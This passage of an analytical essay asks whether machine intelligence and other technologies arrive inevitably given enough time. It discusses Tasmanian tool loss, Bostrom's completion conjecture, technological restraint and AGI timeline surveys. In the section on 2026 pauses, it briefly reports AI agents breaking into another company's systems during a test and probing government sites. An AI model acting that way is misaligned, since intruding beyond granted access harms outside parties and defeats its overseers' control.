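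Richerson and colleagues argue that a "competitive ratchet" made farming compulsory in the long run. Farmed land feeds more people, so farmers outnumber hunter-gatherers and push them out or persuade them to farm. Farming can spread this way even if some societies would never invent it themselves. In Australia and most of western North America, people were still hunting and gathering on seemingly suitable land when Europeans arrived, after more than 10,000 years of stable climate. Richerson and colleagues treat these regions as slow rather than exceptional, which makes their claim about "the long run" difficult to refute.

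They reject an older theory that population built up slowly through the Ice Age until people had to farm, because populations grow too quickly for that. Even a population growing at 0.1 per cent a year doubles about every 700 years. Over 30,000 years it would double more than 40 times, so people would have run short of food long before the Holocene.

"Impossible" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. Richerson and colleagues can't tell whether drought, low carbon dioxide or unstable weather mattered most, and some records suggest that the climate was also stable for about 10,000 years in the previous warm period. They reply that the people of that time probably weren't yet capable of developing farming. The economist Andrea Matranga, in *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), argues instead that larger differences between the seasons gave people a reason to settle and store food. In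 both theories, farming began because conditions changed, and the preceding 30,000 years had done little to bring it closer.

### What the Tasmanians lost

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea cut their descendants off from the rest of Australia. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of those and hundreds more.

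Henrich (2004) argues in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that the Tasmanians had lost skills their ancestors had. The clearest evidence is the decline of bone tools at a site called Rocky Cape. Seven thousand years ago, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools. By 4,000 years ago there was one for every 15, and by about 3,500 years ago there were none. The Tasmanians probably also lost the skill of making fitted winter clothing, for which they may have used the bone tools. Fish bones disappear from the record too, which may mean that they stopped fishing, although one archaeologist suspects the bones came from the stomachs of seals.

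In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Learners typically fall short by an amount *α*, but the results vary, and the size of that variation is *β*, so a few learners do better than their teacher. With *N* learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + log *N*),

where the logarithm is a natural one. (The constant 0.577 also appeared in Wilf and Ewens's word-guessing formula, because both depend on the most extreme of many random results.) The average rises only if *N* is greater than

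e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577).

A skill needs about 620 learners to keep improving if its *α*/*β* is 7, about 1,700 if it is 8, and about 4,600 if it is 9. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had between 800 and 1,000 learners. If the rising sea reduced the pool from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with a ratio of 8 would have gone from slowly improving to slowly decaying, while one with a ratio of 7 would have kept improving. This fits the finding that Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer while the bone tools disappeared.

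For any skill below the threshold, every generation does worse on average than the last, so the loss grows with time. The argument that enough time makes any technology inevitable usually assumes that people keep what they have already learned. In this model, they keep it only if enough of them are in contact with one another.

Before Henrich's paper, several archaeologists had argued that the Tasmanians gave up tools they didn't need, since grease may protect against wet and cold better than clothing, and seals are a richer food than fish. Henrich responds that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived on similar food in a colder place and had bows, nets, sewn clothes and sturdy bark canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This makes it hard to explain the Tasmanians' loss of tools by climate, though it is only one comparison.

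The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian technology was adequate for its setting, and that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools doesn't depend on population size. Henrich (2006) replied that by "skill" he had also meant knowledge. In 2016, Krist Vaesen, Mark Collard and colleagues argued that models like Henrich's link population to technology only under implausible conditions, and that archaeological and ethnographic evidence contradicts the models' predictions. Henrich and others responded that the critics had overlooked evidence linking larger populations to faster innovation.

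One of the disputed conditions is whom people learn from. Henrich calculated that if many children copy their parents instead of the best practitioner, skills change more slowly but the population threshold stays the same. He got that result by assuming that children who copy their parents match them on average. If they fall short as other learners do, a society needs more people to maintain the same skill. So the exact thresholds deserve little trust, and population may not be the right explanation for the loss of the bone tools, though the loss itself is much better established than any theory about it.

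### A million and a half years of hand axes

The longest test of whether time brings new technologies began before our species existed. About 1.76 million years ago, toolmakers in East Africa began chipping stones into the teardrop-shaped hand axes known as Acheulean. Roughly a million and a half years later, their successors across much of Africa, Europe and Asia were still making recognisably similar ones. That is about 60,000 generations at 25 years each, compared with fewer than 500 between the first farmers and us.

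The tradition did change, though very little compared with anything in recorded history. Later hand axes were often thinner and more symmetrical, and by the end some toolmakers used fire and knew better ways of preparing stone.

Archaeologists disagree about why. The toolmakers had smaller brains than ours for most of the period, and they may have been poor at imitating one another. They lived in small, scattered groups, which would matter if Henrich is right. A hand axe is also a good tool for butchering an animal, so there may have been little demand for anything else. Raymond Corbey and colleagues, including Vaesen and Collard, suggested in 2016 that the makers inherited part of the design genetically, much as some birds inherit part of their song. On most of these explanations, the chance of a better tool appearing in any given year was very low and did not rise just because time passed.

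### One to ten million years

On 7 October 1903 a piloted flying machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley fell into the Potomac River. Two days later the *New York Times* published an editorial headed "Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly". The writer supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might take a thousand years to evolve easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. By that reasoning, mathematicians and engineers working continuously might produce a real flying machine in one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial was published.

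The writer correctly predicted that flight would come eventually, but misjudged how long it would take by a factor of more than five million. The editorial's estimates were far too low for birds and far too high for engineers, but correcting the estimates for birds would not have made the forecast accurate. Evolution has to wait for each variation to arise and spread through a population, while the Wrights tested about 200 model wings in two months, using a small wind tunnel they built in 1901. They could also use a light petrol engine, which nobody had been able to build a few decades earlier. Langley's unpiloted models had already flown more than half a mile in 1896.

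People much closer to the problem misjudged it too. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for 50 years. Moravec made the opposite mistake about machine intelligence, expecting engineers to match in a decade or two what evolution had taken hundreds of millions of years to produce. The time evolution took was no guide in either case, because we can't infer from it how quickly engineers can make and test their attempts.

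### Counting tries instead of years

A larger population makes more attempts at an invention each year. The Population Reference Bureau estimates, very roughly, that 117 billion people have been born in the past 190,000 years or so, only about 9 billion of them before 8000 BCE. Less than 8 per cent of the births occurred in the first 95 per cent of that time. If invention depended only on the number of years, we would expect nearly all inventions to have come before farming.

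Those people also have to hear of one another's work. During the First World War, according to research that Clancy describes, scientists cited work from the enemy side 85 per cent less, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. After the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had stumped him for 20 years to a Soviet colleague and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. American mathematicians had had time to work on the problem, but they had been cut off from the people who knew most about it.

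Demand affects what happens after an invention as well as whether anyone attempts it. Kelly reports that two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented a transistor within months of Bell Labs, but Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no sign that they built carts. They had no horses or oxen to pull them. Another thousand years would probably not have changed that, but after the Spanish brought both animals, carts were on Mexican roads within a few decades.

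## Can people refuse a possible technology for good?

People refuse a technology when they could build it and have some reason to, but decide against it. The toymakers of ancient Mexico did not refuse the cart, because they had no animals to pull one. If everyone who could build a technology refused it for ever, the hazard would stay at zero, and premise 2 of the argument from enough time would fail even though nothing in nature prevented the technology.

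### What Bostrom's conjecture predicts

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, stated in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

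Bostrom pictures a box of large but finite volume, which stands for every basic capability that technology could provide. Research is sand that people pour into the box. Where they pour decides which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills up. Funding decisions can therefore change the order and timing of capabilities but not the final list. He reasons that progress elsewhere makes a neglected capability easier to reach, until even a tiny effort is enough or somebody reaches it by an indirect route.

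EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* leaves out the words "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. That version is easy to doubt because, as Grace (2022) points out in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, nobody has any reason to build a machine that spreads caviar on roads. "Basic" seems to mean broad abilities, such as flight, rather than particular devices. But if we call a capability important only once somebody has obtained it, no missing capability could count against the conjecture.

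The condition raises a similar worry. If "efforts" meant efforts towards the capability in question, the conjecture would be nearly true by definition, since people would probably have stopped working on any capability that nobody obtained. Bostrom can't mean this, because he insists that the conjecture is not a tautology and describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be possible but so difficult that even endless effort wouldn't reach it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even though research in general continues.

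So the condition concerns research as a whole, and the conjecture makes a real prediction that nobody will hold back one important capability forever while everything else advances. Bostrom supports it with a mechanism rather than a record of cases. He presents it as a bold version of the milder idea that *most* such capabilities will arrive in the long run. The conjecture also has no deadline, so a capability still missing in the year 3000 wouldn't refute it.

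Bostrom allows for two kinds of restraint. People who obtain a capability needn't use it, so a civilisation could know how to build a weapon and never build one. (This distinction may not help much with machine intelligence, because developers usually find out what a system can do by building it.) Research as a whole could also stop. Bostrom imagines a very stable political system, with far greater powers of surveillance than any today, that chooses to keep things as they are. His conjecture applies only if research continues, so such a halt wouldn't disprove it.

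### From "achievable" to "achieved"

The physicist David Deutsch makes a claim that can sound like the same guarantee. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anything the laws of nature don't forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if some change could never come about, whatever anyone knew, that would itself be a regularity in nature, and a law of nature would explain it.

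Even if Deutsch is right, people may never acquire the knowledge they need. Suppose someone encrypts a message with a 256-bit key and then loses the key. Anyone who knew the key could read the message at once, so reading it is achievable in Deutsch's sense. But an ordinary computer that tried the keys one by one would need more energy than the Sun will ever give off, and there may be no better way to find the right key.

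People must also want the knowledge. Deutsch doesn't assume they will, since he thinks most societies in history were "static" and suppressed new ideas. His claim is a strong version of premise 1, and the argument from enough time still needs the other three premises.

### The incentive to build

The best recent case against refusal rests on competition. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that flows into a valley by the easiest path. They argue that barriers can only delay its arrival. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This is a reason to check their examples closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

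Their evidence includes multiple discovery and similarities between societies that had no contact, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish. The argument about refusal is separate. If a technology quickly gives its users a large advantage and nothing else does the same job, anyone who abstains falls behind those who use it. A few builders are therefore enough to put pressure on everyone else.

Barnett and colleagues think that AI that replaces workers entirely will be such a technology. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. If the same is true of most jobs, a country that limited itself to tools for human workers would grow much more slowly than its rivals.

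Several attempts to control technologies have failed. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press but didn't stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

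In all three cases, governments were trying to stop the spread of a technology that already existed. Copying a working design is usually much easier than producing the first one. The examples support the claim that governments struggle to contain an existing technology, but they are weak evidence about whether people can leave one unbuilt.

Nuclear weapons are a better example, because developing the first one was enormously expensive. The Guardian quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who says that if the United States had not built a bomb during the Second World War, it isn't clear to him when, or possibly even if, anyone would have. The Americans hurried because they wrongly believed that Germany was ahead. Zelikow's doubt about the date is reasonable, since physicists in several countries understood chain reactions but only one country paid for a full-scale wartime effort. It's harder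 to believe that nobody would ever have built a bomb, because the physics was widely known and the military advantage would have remained.

The history of nuclear weapons since 1945 doesn't fully support either side. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but several times as many could probably build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had made. Some of the countries that abstain rely on an ally's weapons, which are close to a substitute. Still, many governments have turned down an "overwhelming" military advantage for decades.

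### Nuclear power and human cloning

Barnett and colleagues consider two apparent counterexamples. Many countries have restricted nuclear power, but the essay argues that they could do so because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric power do much the same job at a similar price. As far as is known, nobody has cloned a human being, but cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. It has also been feasible for only about one generation, so the lack of human clones is little evidence that people can refuse a technology for good.

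Luke Drago, the founder of another AI company, replies in the essay *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute. The title compares the belief that technology is inevitable to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago objects that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim halfway through. They begin by saying that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. By the end, they say only that people can't forgo a technology that gives quick and overwhelming advantages, and they accept that delay may be possible.

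Narrowing a claim is reasonable if the narrower version can be tested. Drago argues that this one can't, because its defenders can always say that a technology nobody built must not have offered a decisive advantage. That risk is real, so a fair test would require researchers to decide which technologies offer large, quick and irreplaceable advantages before they know whether anyone built them.

Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Suppose that human cloning has been feasible since then and that, unless people have permanently refused it, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody does it. The chance of no human clone in 30 years would be about 55 per cent without permanent refusal, compared with 100 per cent with it. Thirty years without a clone is therefore less than twice as likely if people have permanently refused, so Barnett and colleagues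 are right that it is weak evidence of permanent refusal.

After 200 years, the same calculation would favour refusal by about 57 to one. So evidence could count against them, but only if they said how likely they think cloning is in any given period. It is reasonable for them to reply today that only one generation has passed, but without a rate or a date they could give the same kind of reply after two generations or ten.

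Other critics of the idea that the future is fixed stress how much can depend on one person. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A different decision might have led to nuclear war. This is a serious objection to the claim that events will unfold in "roughly the same way" whatever anyone does. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people can't refuse a technology for good, because if a war destroyed the laboratories, nobody would have decided to leave the technology unbuilt.

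### What people have held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people seem to have slowed down out of caution or for ethical reasons, including fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives and human genetic engineering. According to her list, the American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

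Grace adds that progress can be slow even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people often suppose. Penicillin supports that conclusion about timing, but the first serious attempt took only a few years to produce a usable drug.

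AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for narrower cases, in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but holds back because it would harm others. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three such cases.

One technology that people have resisted is geoengineering, meaning here the release of particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. It could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Scientists and campaigners have opposed even small experiments. Another is nuclear power, which some countries have given up or made very expensive. American safety rules multiplied the cost of building a plant by about ten. A third is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.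 Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

Geoengineering comes closest to a counterexample to Barnett and colleagues' argument. It would work within months or years, one rich country could pay for it, and cutting emissions is a much slower substitute. But a country that cooled the planet would also benefit its rivals, so it would gain no competitive advantage. AI Impacts sees this as the main doubt about all three cases, because the gains to society were huge but it isn't clear how much any one decision-maker could have captured. A vaccine company, for instance, might have earned little extra by finishing two months sooner. AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of the value from AI than they could from nuclear power or geoengineering, so these precedents are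 less encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI.

Restraint can also strengthen itself. Nuclear plants used to get cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, because builders learned from experience. From about 1970, opposition and regulation reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and the plants stayed expensive. This effect counteracts Bostrom's mechanism, in which general progress makes a neglected technology steadily easier to develop.

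Either effect can be the larger one. Reactors have few other uses, so hardly anybody else was making their parts cheaper. AI runs on computer chips, which improve for many reasons. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing tenfold every 6.7 years, a training run that costs $500 million today will cost about $500,000 in 20 years and about $500 in 40. A ban on such runs would become much harder to enforce unless it also covered the chips.

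### Delay, partial restraint and permanent refusal

Lists of restrained technologies mix different kinds of cases. Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, made a similar complaint about Grace's essay, saying that her ways of slowing down AI seemed "pretty different in nature". A larger survey by the AI governance researcher Maas separates delay, restraint and abandonment after development. Many of its roughly 160 candidate cases still need investigation.

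The argument from enough time depends on whether anybody, anywhere, ever builds the technology. The ban on strep A vaccine trials was a delay, because it ended. Italy's ban on nuclear power was partial restraint, because France went on building reactors. Permanent refusal would require every possible builder to abstain forever, and no example can be confirmed, because any refusal that has lasted until now could still end.

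Geoengineering shows how one person's decision can weaken a refusal. Scientists proposed the idea in 1974, and for decades most climate researchers avoided it, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. This restarted much of the research, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Nobody has yet deployed the technology on a large scale.

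Refusing a technology for good is hard because the refusal fails the first time anyone builds it. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of keeping up a refusal it inherits. The refusal then has a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 generations, or about 500 years, and a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. The chance of success also falls as the number of potential builders grows. If ten countries each have a 1 per cent chance of defecting in any decade, independently of one another, the chance that all of them abstain for a century is 37 per cent.

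This is the argument from enough time applied to refusal, and it has the same weak point. It assumes the chance of defection doesn't fade. If that chance is 5 per cent in the first generation and shrinks by a fifth with each later one, the refusal has a 78 per cent chance of lasting for ever. Laws and treaties can lower the chance for a while, but somebody has to keep enforcing them. The fall is more likely to last if people stop wanting the technology.

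One way to reduce the demand is to invent a substitute. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised until it could compete with fossil fuels. He hopes developers can likewise make AI that assists workers competitive with AI that replaces them. His example shows that people can influence which of two technologies improves first, but not that they can give up the older one, since the world still burns enormous amounts of coal, oil and gas.

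Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, come closer to being refused for good. Countries agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and cheap replacements that worked nearly as well removed most of the incentive to keep making them. But the ban still required monitoring. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

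A temporary delay can also matter a great deal. Grace thinks that people who discuss AI often treat a delay as worthless if it can't last for ever. At 500,000 deaths a year, strep A would have killed about 15 million people during a 30-year ban on vaccine trials. A vaccine might have failed, or protected only some of them, but those 30 years were important even though the ban ended.

### The pauses of 2026

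AI companies have recently shown that they can pause some of their work temporarily. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

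On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the speed of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with him. Later that month OpenAI announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

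These pauses show that companies can delay work despite competition, which Barnett and colleagues never denied. None of the pauses was a refusal, because the companies stopped only particular kinds of work, for a limited time or until they had better safeguards, and still intended to build more capable systems. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. Competitors also kept going, and Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, September 2026).

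### When building is against the builder's interest

The incentive to build could also disappear if the technology is too dangerous for the builder. Grace illustrates this with a game. Two rivals each decide whether to build, which costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds, it takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. Building is then the better choice whatever the rival does. A builder gains 9 instead of nothing if the rival abstains, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the rival builds.

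Now suppose that there is a probability *p* that building destroys everything that both sides own. A lone builder pays 1, loses 10 with probability *p* and gains 10 otherwise, which comes to

9 − 20*p*

on average. This is better than nothing only if *p* is below 45 per cent. If the rival is going to build anyway, abstaining loses 10 for certain, while building loses 1 + 10*p* on average, so building is better as long as *p* is below 90 per cent.

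| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the rival abstains | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | build | build |
| 45% to 90% | abstain | build |
| Above 90% | abstain | abstain |

Grace made up the payoffs, so the thresholds are meaningless. The lesson is that a race requires a prize worth having. If building the technology would almost certainly be fatal, people who know the danger don't need a treaty to abstain.

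That is a demanding requirement, because builders act on their own estimates. If a hundred laboratories judge the danger separately, the most optimistic one may build even though the other 99 abstain. A refusal based on danger would also end if researchers found a way to make the technology safe, because *p* would fall and the incentive to build would return. People who refuse for this reason may not want the refusal to be permanent.

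### Inevitability as a self-fulfilling belief

In the middle row of the table, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, building is the better choice if you think your rival is more than 20 per cent likely to build. Two rivals who each expect the other to build will therefore both build, and each will lose 6 units on average. If each had expected the other to abstain, both could have abstained and lost nothing.

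Fisher and Severini make this argument about machine intelligence. They trace it to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to build superintelligent machines. People who think such machines are bound to come feel intense pressure to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if machine intelligence becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. The American atomic bomb is a partial precedent, since the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead helped to produce it.

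The argument gives a plausible cause but no measurement of it. Companies would have reason to build profitable machines even if they thought nobody else would. If the outcome does depend on what competitors believe, it isn't inevitable in the strong sense, because their beliefs could change.

Drago suspects that Barnett and colleagues call automation inevitable to recruit scarce engineers who might otherwise work on something else. He says that people who truly thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to do anything for it, and notes that Karl Marx campaigned for a revolution he regarded as a law of history. This goes too far, because someone can consistently believe that a technology will certainly arrive and work to bring it sooner, which is what Barnett and colleagues say they want. But this reply works only if the date depends on what people choose to do.

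The belief can also affect what lawmakers attempt. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements from about 15 hours of testimony by theme, and one recurring theme was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can obtain the published algorithms and send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor.

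Dally's point gives good reason to doubt that a government could take back algorithms that already exist, but much less reason to think that nobody could limit the training of larger systems, which requires huge numbers of specialised chips. Leach also sees a contradiction in the testimony of industry representatives, who described AI as unstoppable and yet so fragile that strict regulation might hold it back. They could answer that AI will arrive somewhere anyway and that regulation would only decide which country leads, but this assumes that other countries wouldn't adopt similar rules.

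Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcement. His forecast was accurate for 2023, but he was also one of the few people who could propose a law requiring a pause, and by dismissing the possibility he made it less likely. Leach's study doesn't show how much difference this made, because she examined what people said at the hearings, not why Congress did or didn't act.

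## What can a forecast of machine intelligence take from "eventually"?

The senators and witnesses who called AI unstoppable did not have to say when machine intelligence would arrive. Suppose that they were right and that it will certainly arrive at some point. This certainty is compatible with almost any date, as four constant hazards show, counted from late 2026:

| Chance of arrival each year | Year when the total chance reaches 50% | Chance by 2040 | Chance of ever arriving |
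|---|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 2030 | 91% | certain |
| 2.8% | 2050 | 33% | certain |
| 0.93% | 2100 | 12% | certain |
| 0.07% | 3000 | 1% | certain |

Someone who knows only that machine intelligence will eventually arrive has no reason to prefer one row of the table to another. Waiting can rule out particular rows without disproving eventual arrival. If nobody had built machine intelligence by 2100, the first row would be almost impossible to believe, because at that hazard the chance of waiting so long is about 3 in a million. But a defender of eventual arrival could then choose a later row with a lower hazard.

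A forecaster who becomes certain that machine intelligence will eventually arrive need not think it much more likely to arrive soon. Suppose she gives it a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, a 40 per cent chance of arriving later and a 20 per cent chance of never arriving. If an argument then convinces her that "never" is impossible, she has to reassign that 20 per cent. Spreading it in proportion to the rest would raise her figure for 2050 to 50 per cent. But if she doubted that it would ever arrive because she thought it might be extraordinarily difficult, she should assign most of the 20 per cent to dates centuries from now, and her figure for 2050 should hardly change.

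### How far ahead should anyone forecast?

Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about the future of AI often disagree about history and forecasting rather than about the technology. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each camp into strong and weak versions.

Strong transformationalists treat the outcome as inevitable. Vinge wrote in 1983 that we could be more certain of a technological singularity, a transformation beyond which human affairs would be unrecognisable, than of the technical route to it, which nobody could yet predict. He called the route "not important". It may not matter to a claim that the singularity will happen eventually, but it matters a great deal to a claim about when, because someone who doesn't know the route can't say how much of it remains. Vinge did give dates in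 1993, saying he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates on trends in computer hardware, because his belief in inevitability could not have supplied them.

Bostrom is Fisher and Severini's example of a weak transformationalist. He thought a radical transformation was likely if technological trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible, but he didn't think anyone could guarantee either condition.

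Weak sceptics, such as Modis, also make long-range forecasts but fit different curves. Strong sceptics doubt that such forecasts are worth making. The philosopher Margaret Boden thinks so many obstacles stand between existing AI and general intelligence that long-range predictions don't deserve much attention. When Acemoglu estimated AI's economic effects in 2024, he deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead.

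Acemoglu's ten-year limit is reasonable, but declining to forecast the 2050s is different from forecasting that nothing will happen in them. Even within that limit, he disagrees with some of the people who expect machine intelligence soon, because his ten years end in 2034 and they think it will probably have arrived by then.

According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who thinks machine intelligence is on the horizon has to argue that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. This is a fair description of what Kurzweil has to defend. Someone who expects machine intelligence within ten years has less to defend, because the relevant trends need to last only that long.

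### The reply from short timelines

People who expect machine intelligence soon can accept that "eventually" gives no date and reply that they never relied on it. They can point to a government deciding whether to fund an AI inspectorate until 2040. The inspectorate will almost certainly have to deal with machine intelligence in that time if the top row of the table is right, and almost certainly won't if the bottom row is right. Both rows make eventual arrival certain, so that certainty can't help the government choose.

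Some decisions do depend on the long run. Someone who is sure that machine intelligence will arrive one day has a reason to think research on controlling it will be useful one day. But they can't work out how soon to start that research from this certainty, or from Harris's claim that any rate of progress is enough.

In a report for the research organisation RAND, drafted largely by language models under human direction, Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts much as military planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The report also recommends choosing in advance which events would force a rethink, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks by themselves, or automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are more useful than "eventually" because people can tell whether they have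 happened. Planners still need rough probabilities, since no government can prepare for every plausible event.

The other version of the reply is that a near-term forecast of machine intelligence has to rest on evidence of what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving, not on the centuries of research that might follow. If someone proved that all research would end for good in 2100, the argument from enough time would fail, but a forecast that machine intelligence has a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034 would barely change.

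Both versions of the reply give up the argument from enough time in favour of dated forecasts.

### Where the surveys put "never"

A dated forecast has to allow for the possibility that the technology never arrives, and surveys of experts do this in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

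The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of agreement before 2100 and, if so, a median year of 2050. To get the overall chance by each date, we have to multiply by 80 per cent:

| By | Chance, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance |
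|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

So the answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. If the overall chance rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50 per cent around 2057. Both figures are approximate, because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median year. Superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

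The remaining 20 per cent covers the possibilities that AGI never arrives, that it arrives after 2100, and that it exists before then without convincing most of the panel. The probability that AGI never arrives could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 20 per cent.

AI Impacts took a different approach in its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047.

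The condition that there be no "major negative disruption" removes one way for premise 4 to fail, much as Bostrom's conjecture does. If the only disruption were a catastrophe with a constant risk of 0.2 per cent a year, dropping the condition would barely change a forecast for 2047, since the chance of a catastrophe in the 24 years to 2047 is about 5 per cent. But the term could also include wars and depressions that interrupt research, so the difference may be larger.

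The method of combining answers also can't represent "never". Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the researchers fitted a gamma distribution to them, a flexible curve for waiting times that always rises to 100 per cent eventually. Someone who thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that the machines never arrive can't name a year by which they are 90 per cent likely to have arrived. A fitted curve can approximate this person's view by putting a lot of probability in the very distant future, so the problem affects late dates more than early ones.

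The wording of the question matters more for the near future. Half of the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, and the other half gave a probability for each fixed year. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

An even larger gap appeared when the survey asked about occupations instead of tasks. The forecast probability that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply reached 10 per cent only in 2037 and 50 per cent in 2116. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume undisturbed science, so people answering about occupations may have been expecting disruption. That is very unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the forecast for tasks would be at roughly 30 per cent by 2037, and disruption would have to prevent about two-thirds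 of the successes expected by then.

The next survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial newspaper Portfolio, reports that the 50 per cent date had moved to 2042 for all tasks and to 2098 for all occupations. In the first survey, in 2016, the date for tasks was 2061, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

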